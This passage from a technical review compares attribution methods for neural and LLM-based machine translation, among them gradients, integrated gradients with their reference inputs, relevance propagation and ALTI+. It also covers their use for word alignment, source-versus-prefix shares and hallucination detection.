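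They also tried averaging the entries of that vector, but found that using its length always worked better. For Input × Gradient, the average equals gradient times embedding divided by the number of entries, so it keeps the sign. So without smoothing, the signed score again did worse on Transformers, in line with the AERs of 77.7 and 51.1.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also multiplied gradients by the encoder's final vectors instead of the embeddings, and this gradient score did produce some of the most useful maps, ranking in the top three with attention and value zeroing. The gradient doesn't pass back through the encoder's layers, which may avoid much of the noise. Like an attention weight, though, the score belongs to a position in the sentence more than to a single word.

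Plain gradients look better in large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on German passages followed by English translations. For each score, it replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of the text pieces with zero embeddings and measured the average fall in the log-probability of the correct next piece. A larger fall means that the model relied more on the replaced pieces.

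| Model | Random pieces | Gradient norm | Input × Gradient | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.30 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.41 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.18 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Both plain scores did far better than chance, and neither was consistently better than the other. These results can't be compared directly with AER, because a score can identify several influential pieces without ranking the right source word first, and those pieces may include English words already written.

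Fisher Scope, which had the largest fall for every model in the table, is the gradient norm for the direction of change that would most alter the probabilities of all possible next pieces together. *Jacobian Scopes* recommends it where several translations are plausible, as in a line of Dante for which the model's leading candidates each began a different phrasing. But it doesn't explain a particular target word, because its scores don't depend on which word the model produces. "Sitzt" would get the same score whether the model produced "bench" or "bank".

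Neither of these 2026 comparisons included SmoothGrad. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language models and vision-language models, compared SmoothGrad with plain gradients and integrated gradients, and found integrated gradients the most reliable of the three.

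## Integrated gradients and the choice of reference input

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging gradients over a path instead of measuring them only at the real input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a straight path from a reference input, which represents the absence of information, to the real input. A source word that has already had its full effect may have almost no gradient at the end of the path, but it must have affected the output earlier on the path.

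For image models the reference input can be a black image. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use zero embeddings.

### The integral and its approximation

Let $e$ be the embeddings of the source sentence, $e'$ those of the reference input and $P$ the probability of the target word. The score for source word $j$ is

$$\text{IG}_j = (e_j - e'_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{j} P\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\,d\alpha$$

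where $\nabla_j$ is the gradient with respect to that word's embedding and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real sentence. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_j \approx (e_j - e'_j)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{j} P\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

With zero embeddings as the reference, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times embedding, except that the gradient is averaged over scaled-down copies of the sentence. Within each copy, all embeddings are multiplied by the same factor, which differs between copies.

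The function $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-10x})$ is saturated at the input $x = 1$. Its gradient falls from 2.5 at the reference $x = 0$ to 0.00045 at the input, and averages 0.50 along the path. Multiplying this average by the distance between the two points, 1, gives a score of 0.50, which is the full effect of removing the input.

The sum needs enough points to sample the steep part of the function. For this function, 20 steps give 0.44, 50 give 0.475 and 300 give 0.496. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because the model was highly non-linear. At 300 steps, a full map for a 20-word translation takes 6,000 backward passes, ten times as many as SmoothGrad with 30 noisy copies.

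### Sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues based their case for integrated gradients on properties they thought every attribution should have. They distrusted experimental tests because they could not tell whether a bad result came from the altered inputs, the model or the attribution method.

The first property is sensitivity. If the input differs from the reference in only one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this requirement where the function is flat at the input, because the feature's gradient is zero even though changing the feature from its reference value changed the prediction.

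Implementation invariance requires two networks to have the same attributions if they produce the same output for every input, however different they are inside. Otherwise, two training runs could learn the same function with different weights and get different explanations. Integrated gradients has this property because it uses only the gradients of the whole function. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and SHAP have it too.

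Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output between the reference and the real input:

$$\sum_j \text{IG}_j = P(e) - P(e')$$

This follows from calculus, since adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. It also makes the scores checkable, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise using more steps if their sum differs from the total by more than about 5%. Scores from removing one word at a time can't be checked this way because they have no fixed total.

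Completeness fixes the total but barely constrains how it is divided. A method that assigned the whole total to the first source word would also be complete. Integrating along a curved path is complete too, but can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

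The proof doesn't rule out methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the whole change of 1, because $x_1$ is always the smaller number on the straight path. Shapley values give each variable 0.5, because neither has any effect until the other is changed from 0 to its input value. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about uniqueness proofs in general, which fix the class of methods and the path in advance. If a translation model needs both "Park" and "Holz" to choose "bench", their shares may depend on which word takes effect first as the embeddings grow from zero.

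### A map for one sentence

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues gave a first example of integrated gradients in translation. They applied the method to a large recurrent system translating "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. Their reference input had zero embeddings for every token except the start and end markers. The method attributed "Morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and", but they judged the result only by eye.

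He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, made a more systematic study with Transformers and recurrent models. They set all source embeddings to zero for the reference input and used 300 steps. Their printed example is a Transformer's translation of "It has always taken place." as "Elle a toujours eu lieu." The sums in this table are additions to their figures:

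| Source word | Elle | a | toujours | eu | lieu | . | Sum | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| has | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| always | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| taken | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| place | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
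| . | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.38 | | |

"Always" contributes 0.72 to "toujours" (always), as expected. French expresses "taken place" as "eu lieu", literally "had place", and "place" contributes more than "taken" to both "eu" (0.42 against 0.24) and "lieu" (0.45 against 0.11). "Taken" alone would normally become "pris", and "eu" is used here because of "place". The map is therefore a reasonable account of how a model could arrive at the idiom, although a word-by-word annotator might link "eu" to "taken".

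Completeness means that each column should sum to the probability of the French word with the full source minus its probability with a source of zeros, given the same target prefix. For "toujours" the sum is 0.87, so the model must have given the word a probability of at least 0.87 with the full source and at most 0.13 with the zeros. The 0.38 for the full stop is harder to interpret. The model may have given it only a moderate probability even with the full source, or the prefix "Elle a toujours eu lieu" may have made it likely even without the source. He and colleagues print the map without these probabilities, so a reader can only confirm that every column sum lies in the possible range.

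The row sums have no such limit, since the row for a source word that accounts for three French words could sum to almost 3. He et al. use these sums to measure each source word's importance for the whole translation. They convert the sums into positive shares that add to 1 with softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each sum and divides each result by the total of the results.

This step keeps the ranking but shrinks the differences. "Always" has a sum four times that of "It", yet its share is less than twice as large. If "It" had a sum of zero, it would still get a share of 0.09. The shares are therefore better for ranking words than for measuring how much more one word matters than another.

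### Masking the important words

To test the ranking, He and colleagues altered the top one to five words of each source sentence and measured how much the translations deteriorated using BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 based on how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. Altering the top words of a good ranking should lower BLEU quickly.

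They altered words in three ways: deleting them, masking them with zero embeddings, and replacing them with other words of the same part of speech. In Chinese-to-English translation, altering the words ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered BLEU the most in all three cases. With five words altered per sentence, BLEU was more than 4 points lower than after altering random words and about 1 point lower than after altering the words with the most attention. Altering nouns, verbs and adjectives, or frequent words, lowered BLEU only slightly more than altering random words.

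Masking the five top-ranked words cut the Transformer's BLEU by 55% and the recurrent model's by 64%. Integrated gradients also beat attention and random choice for English to French, English to Japanese and all three reverse directions.

Integrated gradients' advantage over attention is less impressive than it looks. He and colleagues took attention from the Transformer's last layer, which was a poor choice for word alignment in other experiments. They also used attention as a stand-in for SOCRAT, which they considered complicated to implement, so the comparison provides little evidence about SOCRAT itself. The masking test is also somewhat circular because it inserts the same zero embeddings that serve as the reference input, but the deletion and replacement tests don't have this problem.

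Erasure, a stronger competitor, masks each source word in turn and ranks the words by how much BLEU falls. It did better than integrated gradients when the test masked one word, and worse when the test masked two or more. Erasure is almost guaranteed to do better on one word because it picks that word by running the same test in advance, using the reference translation. Its ranking is less reliable for several words, as one would expect when words provide overlapping cues. Integrated gradients changes all source words together and needs no reference translation, so its better results on larger groups are more informative. This form of erasure scores whole translations, whereas prediction difference scores the probability of one target word. He and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of probability-based score.

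The test also does not check the individual entries of a map. A method could rank "place" correctly for the whole sentence while attributing the wrong French words to that word.

He and colleagues also asked which kinds of words get the most importance. Words that correspond to two or more target words made up 8.7% of the Chinese source words but received 14.6% of the importance. This is partly built into the method, since such a word collects high scores in several columns. For English to Japanese, prepositions received 17% more importance than their frequency would suggest and punctuation 25% more, while nouns received 8% less. He and colleagues conjecture that punctuation helps the model group words before reordering them for Japanese. Another possibility is that punctuation has a technical role, since Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that Transformers direct attention to the final punctuation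 mark when they need little from the source. (The same importance scores can also point to source words that the model failed to translate.)

### Problems with zero embeddings and the path

A black image is a valid input for an image classifier, but no word has a zero embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that zeros still work because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero vector represents the least important possible word. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects that an untrained vector such as all zeros could by chance lie close to a meaningful word's embedding.

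The inputs along the rest of the path are also unnatural. Halfway along, every source word has half its usual embedding, which corresponds to no real sentence. The gradients there depend on how the model responds to inputs unlike those it was trained on, yet integrated gradients gives them the same weight as gradients near the real sentence.

Layer normalization can make the gradients near the zero reference dominate the result, because it gives almost the same output for a vector scaled to 1% of its length as for the full vector. With the values used earlier, a variance of 1 and a constant of 0.00001, an entry of 1 reaches 95% of its final output in the first 1% of the path, so a coarse sum misses most of the change. For this step alone, a sum with 20 points gives about 0.005 instead of 1, and even 300 points give only about half. The completeness check would reveal the shortfall, but adding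 more points would only measure the gradients near zero more precisely.

This may help explain the method's uneven results on large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* used 20 points per path in its German–English test. In three of the six models, integrated gradients and plain Input × Gradient scored within 0.01 of each other. Integrated gradients was clearly worse in Gemma-3 1B, where log-probability fell by 0.87 against 1.36 for Input × Gradient, and in LLaMA-3.2 3B, where it fell by 0.61 against 0.77. In Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients was the best of all the methods, at 1.34 against 1.17. *Jacobian Scopes* suggests that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention might affect the two methods differently, but leaves the question open.

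### Different references, different scores

A score from integrated gradients is relative to its reference input. If the reference for the saturated function is −1 instead of 0, the score at $x = 1$ is 1.00 instead of 0.50. Both scores are correct, since each measures the change in output from its own reference. The factor $e_j - e'_j$ also gives a score of zero to any word identical to its reference, so if the reference sentence were filled with a real word such as "und", every "und" in the source would score zero.

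For text, researchers have mostly compared zeros, the embedding of a padding token, the embedding of a mask token and the average of all embeddings. The choice of reference mattered a great deal in Enguehard's experiments on three sentiment classifiers. Enguehard removed the top-scoring 20% of words and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On one set of film reviews, switching the reference from padding to the mask token raised this fall from 0.25 to 0.45 for DistilBERT, from 0.23 to 0.41 for RoBERTa and from 0.24 to 0.35 for BERT. The figures for gradient times embedding, which has no reference, barely changed, so the improvement comes from the reference and not from a change in the test.

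Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. Their model, also based on RoBERTa, rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. All four references performed similarly on four collections of texts, but the mask token was consistently the worst. They chose zeros, partly because the model's output with them was closest to zero, which makes the scores add up to roughly the whole prediction.

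That criterion is hard to apply to translation. Replacing the source with zeros leaves the target prefix in place, so a word that is easy to guess from the prefix keeps a high probability at the reference. The scores for that word then add up to the source's contribution rather than to the full prediction.

For a model trained to fill in masked words, the mask token represents a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses it as the reference, so the path runs from a missing word to the real one. Translation models trained without masking have no equivalent token, so it makes sense to compute their attribution maps with two or three references and trust only the attributions that hold across all of them.

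### Attempts at repair

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path to keep it closer to real words. For each source word, their method picks one of the nearest words in the embedding space that lies roughly between the current point and the reference, adjusts it to lie properly between them, and continues from there. The method preserves completeness. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, it reduced the average distance between the path and the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229 or less, depending on how it picked the words. Its explanations beat those of ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, proposed another path of this kind and reported better results on almost all measures for sentiment and question answering.

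But the case for bent paths depends on the reference input. Sanyal and Ren used the padding token as the reference. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token, the straight path caused a larger fall in probability than the bent one in all nine combinations.

Enguehard's own method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, keeps the path straight but moves one word at a time while every other word keeps its real embedding, so the points on the path stay close to the original sentence. In seven of the nine combinations, it caused a larger fall than ordinary integrated gradients.

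Integrating gradients for one word at a time is nearly the same as computing a prediction difference, a method described earlier. Completeness holds for each word separately, so a word's score, before rescaling, equals the prediction for the full sentence minus the prediction with that word masked. Two model runs give this difference exactly, whereas approximating the integral takes many gradients. The method therefore handles redundant cues as poorly as single-word removal does. The word scores, before rescaling, also no longer add up to the effect of masking the whole sentence.

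Enguehard's results can then be read as evidence that masking one word at a time ranks words well, at least for sentiment classifiers. In He and colleagues' translation experiments, single-word erasure did worse than integrated gradients as soon as the test masked two words. The tasks and scores differ too much to say which result would hold for prediction differences in translation. Aghababaei and colleagues found that moving one word at a time improved on ordinary integrated gradients only for texts of up to ten tokens, and only on one of their two measures, while taking ten times as long.

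More steps don't help much either once the sum is reasonably accurate, because the integral can still be over the wrong points. When Enguehard increased the number of steps from 50 to 250 on BERT, the gap in completeness fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the drop in probability after removing the top words only rose from 0.345 to 0.352.

### GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and gradients at a deeper layer

GradientSHAP uses a set of references instead of one. For each sample, it adds a little noise to the input, picks a reference at random from the set, and computes the gradient at a random point on the line between them. It then multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the reference, and averages over the samples. This combines integrated gradients with SmoothGrad and approximates Shapley values, but the result depends on which references are in the set.

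DeepLIFT compares every unit inside the network with its value for the reference input. It passes these differences back layer by layer, so it can credit an input whose gradient is zero. The scores are complete and take about one backward pass to compute, but they violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks that both compute $\max(0, x_1 - 1 - x_2)$ for positive inputs but subtract the 1 at different stages. For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with zeros as the reference, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for one network but 2 and −1 for the other.

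Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed layer gradient times activation from the encoder's final vectors instead of the embeddings. This score needs no reference input. They chose the last layer because the decoder uses that layer's vectors directly.

They compared all these methods on translation by multiplying a small model's attention scores in the encoder by the maps from a trained model, Marian-MT. The table shows how many BLEU points the small model gained:

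| Method | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 3.3 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Input × Gradient | 7.9 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 8.3 | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.6 | 13.1 | 13.4 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 11.8 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| Attention | 20.0 | 28.8 | 25.6 |

Integrated gradients improves on plain Input × Gradient by at most 2.5 points here and takes many times the computation. With maps from the larger mBART model, the difference was at most 0.6 points. However, Nourbakhsh and colleagues reduced each word's vector of scores to its length, which discards the sign and therefore completeness, so the comparison doesn't test the properties that set integrated gradients apart. GradientSHAP came last, which agrees with results on classifiers. Aghababaei and colleagues found GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT the weakest of four methods, though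 each took only a tenth of the time integrated gradients did.

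## Separating the source sentence from the words already translated

A source-only attribution map scores only source words, so a word alignment made from it links a target word to some source word even when the target word depends mainly on the words already translated.

Li and colleagues show this with a Chinese sentence that means "Zheng He is a world famous navigator". Chinese has no articles, so "a" has no counterpart in the source, and the correct alignment leaves it unlinked. Prediction difference nevertheless links it to "hánghǎijiā" (navigator). The link makes some sense, because English needs "a" only before a singular noun. But it doesn't show that the model relies more on "is", the word just before "a" in the translation.

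### Source-driven and prefix-driven words

To find such cases, Li and colleagues apply prediction difference to the prefix as well. They leave the source sentence intact, replace one earlier target word $y_k$ with a zero embedding, and measure how far the probability of $y_t$ falls:

$$R(y_t, y_k) = P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - P(y_t \mid y_{<t}^{\setminus k}, x)$$

Each run with one prefix word missing gives scores for all the target words after it, so a 20-word translation needs about 20 more runs.

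The method then compares the highest score of any source word with the highest score of any prefix word. The target word is source-driven if the source word's score is higher, and prefix-driven otherwise. In the example, the prefix word "is" has the highest score for "a", so "a" is prefix-driven and gets no link to the source.

The Chinese character for "He" in the name "Zheng He" usually means "and", and a statistical translation system that Li and colleagues tried translated it that way. The neural model got the name right, and the prefix scores suggest that this was because "Zheng" was already in the prefix.

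About 70% of the words in the human reference translations were source-driven, both for Chinese to English and for German to English. The AERs for the two groups differ greatly:

| Method | Chinese, source-driven | Chinese, prefix-driven | German, source-driven | German, prefix-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 32.97 | 63.28 | 33.86 | 65.24 |
| Explicit alignment model | 34.44 | 49.73 | 36.03 | 47.34 |
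| fast-align | 31.02 | 50.80 | 22.56 | 38.48 |

Li and colleagues conclude that neural models align words worse than fast-align does because of prefix-driven words. The Chinese results largely support this, since prediction difference trails fast-align by 5.2 points on all words but by only 2.0 on source-driven ones. For German, the gap shrinks only from 15.8 points to 11.3, so most of it has another cause.

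Fast-align doesn't use the translation model, yet it also does 16 to 20 points worse on prefix-driven words. Many of these words are probably hard to align by any method, because they are function words with no clear counterpart in the source.

Sorting target words by their strongest single score can miss redundant cues in the prefix, just as removing one source word at a time misses redundant cues in the source. This rule may then count a target word as source-driven even though the prefix matters more. It also treats a small difference between the top source and prefix scores the same as a large one. Li and colleagues set no minimum difference so that they could classify every word, and they report that other settings don't affect their main conclusions.

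Ferrando and Costa-jussà avoid the first problem by perturbing the whole source sentence, and then the whole prefix, at once. They add random noise to all the source embeddings, run the model many times and measure how much the probability of the target word varies, then do the same with the prefix. This captures the joint effect of several words, but the two results have no fixed total, so they are not shares of the prediction.

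### Relevance propagation

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, obtain such shares with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the model's score for its top-ranked word and passes this amount backwards through the network, layer by layer, without adding or losing any. Each unit divides its amount among the units that feed into it. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ added to unit $j$, and $z^+$ means that negative values count as zero, then (leaving out constant terms) unit $i$ receives

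$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \cdot \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}$$

For example, if three units added 3, 1 and −2, they receive 75%, 25% and nothing. Some of the amount passes from the decoder into the encoder at every decoder layer and ends up on source words. The rest ends up on prefix words. After rescaling, the two shares add up to 1:

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

Integrated gradients also has a fixed total, but its scores can be negative, so one side could have more than 100% of the total. Relevance propagation avoids this by ignoring negative contributions, so it can't show that a word made the prediction less likely. Voita and colleagues chose this version on grounds of plausibility, after looking at maps that included negative contributions and finding them unreasonable.

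They trained a Transformer on a million English–French sentence pairs and found that the source share falls as the translation gets longer, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence marker. The source share was higher when the prefix came from the model's own translation than from a human reference. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that prediction difference aligns the model's own translations relatively well.

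When Voita and colleagues supplied a prefix from an unrelated sentence, the source share dropped sharply, even if the prefix was only one token long. Replacing 10% of the target words with random words during training made the model rely more on the source after such a prefix, while replacing source words had the opposite effect. One would expect these changes if the shares reflect how the model works, so they are some evidence that the method is faithful, at least on average. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million pairs, also had higher source shares.

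### ALTI+

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, introduce ALTI+, which needs neither gradients nor changes to the input. It uses the fact that the output vector of an attention step is a sum of transformed input vectors, plus a constant. An input contributes more if its transformed vector is closer to the output. With $\tilde{x}$ for the output, $T_j$ for the transformed vector of input $j$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ for the sum of a vector's absolute entries, the contribution is

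$$c_j = \frac{\max(0, \|\tilde{x}\|_1 - \|\tilde{x} - T_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0, \|\tilde{x}\|_1 - \|\tilde{x} - T_k\|_1)}$$

Suppose the output (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 0). Their Manhattan distances from the output are 1 and 3, so their contributions are 0.75 and 0.25. ALTI+ computes these contributions for every layer and multiplies them along each path from an input word to the final layer. It then adds up the paths from each source or prefix word to get that word's share.

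In the penultimate decoder layer of a German–English Transformer, ALTI+ contributions had an average alignment error rate of 38.8 over five training runs, compared with 47.7 for attention weights. But ALTI+ doesn't cover the step that turns the final vector into word probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike gradients, it therefore can't explain a particular output word.

The two methods also differ on the source's end-of-sentence marker. Voita and colleagues found that it influenced the translation more than any other source token, while Ferrando and colleagues confirmed that its vector contributed almost nothing when the decoder read from the encoder. These results don't strictly contradict each other. They come from different models, and the first traces relevance back to the input while the second concerns a step between encoder and decoder. Still, percentages from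 one method may not match those from the other.

In a multilingual model with 418 million parameters, the source share was much lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than for the reverse directions. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the model is more likely to stop relying on the source when the prefix is in a language with little training data, though they say this needs more research. The source share dropped similarly when they induced hallucinations in the German–English model by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix.

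### Detecting hallucinations by source share

A hallucination is a translation, often fluent, that is partly or wholly unrelated to the source. If the model produced it mainly from the prefix, its source share should be low. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested this on hallucinations from a German–English Transformer that had not been deliberately induced. They averaged the ALTI+ source share over each translation's words and treated a low average as a possible sign of hallucination.

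Their data came from an earlier study, in which professional annotators labelled 3,415 translations that other detection methods had flagged. The annotators found 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less serious errors. The table gives two measures of detection. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random other translation, so guessing scores 50. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations. LaBSE is a separate model that compares the meanings of the source and the translation.

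| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the translation | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

For fully detached hallucinations, whose entire content lacks support in the source, the source share has more than twice the precision of log-probability and nearly matches LaBSE. For hallucinations in general, it is no clear improvement. Its precision is 12.5%, only slightly better than the 9.5% from flagging every translation. Dale and colleagues suggest that this is because the source share is averaged over the whole translation, so a few invented words hardly lower it if the rest is sound.

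They also used the source share to repair translations. For each of 200 source sentences, they generated ten alternatives by leaving dropout switched on, and kept the one with the highest source share. Annotators judged 49% of these translations correct, compared with 20% of the originals. Choosing by LaBSE instead gave 56% correct. For translations that were already correct, choosing by source share slightly lowered an automatic quality score, so it is better to apply the method only to translations a detector has flagged.

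Hallucinations do not always have a low source share. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, provoked hallucinations in an English–Chinese Transformer by misspelling or capitalizing words in the source sentence or inserting a token at its start. They used the same kind of relevance propagation as Voita and colleagues and found that 2,200 hallucinations had a slightly higher source share than the model's translations of the undamaged sentences.

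This is possible because the share measures how much the model used the source, not whether it used the source correctly. Xu and colleagues found two better signs. In hallucinations, the contributions were concentrated on a few source tokens and stayed on the same tokens from one step to the next. A measure of this second pattern was about two standard deviations higher for fluent hallucinations than for normal translations. A detector built on these patterns did better than log-probability and other simple baselines on hallucinations the researchers had not provoked.

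More recent evidence from attention weights supports the same conclusion. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports that attention is more concentrated in hallucinated translations than in correct ones (0.296 against 0.249) and moves less between steps (0.082 against 0.124).

A detector's success in one language pair is also weak evidence that it will work in others. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) retested earlier detectors on 18 translation directions and found that conclusions from a single language pair largely did not hold. The *HalOmi* dataset has only 145 to 197 examples per language pair, according to *OTTAWA* (2024), so its results for any one pair are uncertain.

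*Fact over Fiction* (2026) instead describes a separately trained detector for Sinhala-to-English translation, with an AUROC of 97.2, compared with 88.0 for log-probability and 88.2 for LaBSE. Removing the source sentence or substituting another reduced the detector's performance to chance, which confirms that it compares the translation with the source. But these tests don't show what the translation model used.

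### When a large language model translates

A large language model reads the instructions, the source sentence and the target prefix as one sequence, so *AlignAtt4LLM* had to record which positions held the source text. Many prompts also contain example translations. A low source share therefore no longer implies a high prefix share, because the credit may have gone to an example or an instruction.

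In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) measured how the credit divides by applying a version of ALTI to LLaMA-2, a general language model, and Tower, which is LLaMA-2 trained further for translation. Both models have 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five example translations, and the tests covered German and Russian to and from English, with more than 1,000 sentences in each direction.

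In Tower, the source sentence contributed more than any single part of an example throughout the translation. The prefix gained influence as it grew, and the source lost some influence near the end, much as Voita and colleagues had found in older models. The examples had more influence in LLaMA-2 than in Tower. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that the examples are less necessary for teaching Tower the task because its further training included translated sentence pairs.

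Earlier examples got more credit than later ones. In German-to-English translation, the first of the five examples got the most credit in over 95% of cases in the models not trained on sentence pairs, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A task description at the start of the prompt got little credit, so position alone doesn't explain the pattern. When Zaranis and colleagues made the last example a copy of the test sentence with its translation, the earlier examples' advantage shrank, especially in Tower.

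Part of this pattern could still come from the method. In these models, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so an early word has more paths to the output, and ALTI adds up paths. Removing the first example and measuring the change in probability would be a useful check.

Low source shares sometimes revealed hallucinations here too. In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first example instead of translating the new sentence, and the source contributed only about a quarter as much as the source side of that example. The results for whole test sets were mixed:

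| Model and direction | Fully detached hallucinations | AUROC of low source share |
|---|---|---|
| Tower, German to English | 11 | 97.3 |
| Tower, English to Russian | 10 | 88.7 |
| LLaMA-2, English to Russian | 23 | 52.3 |

These figures are rough because there were so few cases and another language model labelled them. Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of an example, which lowers the source share. LLaMA-2's usually weren't copies, and the source share detected them no better than chance. The source share was also low at the start of some correct translations, where the model relied on similar examples for the first few words and then used the source more.

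*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models' hallucinations are mostly output in the wrong language, surplus text and failed attempts to translate. If a model adds an invented remark to a correct translation, the average source share may look normal. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) detects hallucinations with a separate model that compares meanings, which also works when the translation model's internals are unavailable.

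### What the model already knows

The shares of source, prefix, examples and instructions leave out what the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*) studied this on tasks other than translation. They used four attribution methods, most of which measure how the response changes when parts of the prompt are missing. Their main test used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security, each with six passages of background text. They trained three language models further on documents that included the sources of three of each question's passages, then compared the attributions before and after this training.

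The rankings of the passages changed considerably, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. For three of the methods, the scores also shifted lower, as one would expect if a model no longer needs a passage whose content it has learned. Trinh and colleagues then used the scores to predict which passages came from the training documents. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

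Trinh and colleagues consider the changed rankings unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should get credit even if the model already knows its content. But if the score is meant to measure a passage's effect on the answer, a score near zero is accurate when removing the passage has no effect. Further training also changes the model, so a faithful attribution may have to change with it. The failure to identify the training passages is also less surprising than it sounds, since the methods weren't designed for this and Trinh and colleagues had to devise rules for converting scores into labels.

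The same ambiguity could arise in translation when a model has memorized the text. The German version of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights begins "Alle Menschen sind frei und gleich an Würde und Rechten geboren". A model that has memorized the English version could continue "All human beings are born free and equal in" with "dignity" even if "Würde" (dignity) were missing from the source. "Würde" would then have a low prediction difference even though "dignity" translates it. A model can't predict the content of an ordinary sentence without the source, so this problem should be less common than in question answering, but no experiment has yet measured how common it is.

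## Finding translation errors and tracing gender choices

If a translation model skips a source word, that word should have had little influence on the translation. Attribution scores can therefore help find errors when there is no human translation to compare with. Researchers have also used them to study why a model chose one form of a word over another, most often the masculine over the feminine.

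### Source words missing from the translation

In 2019, He and colleagues tested whether low importance scores reveal untranslated words. Ten native Chinese speakers, at least two per sentence, checked 500 translations by a Chinese-to-English Transformer and found 553 untranslated words in 178 sentences. The researchers then flagged the source words with the lowest scores and compared them with the annotators' list. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged words that are real errors) with recall (the share of errors that the method flags).

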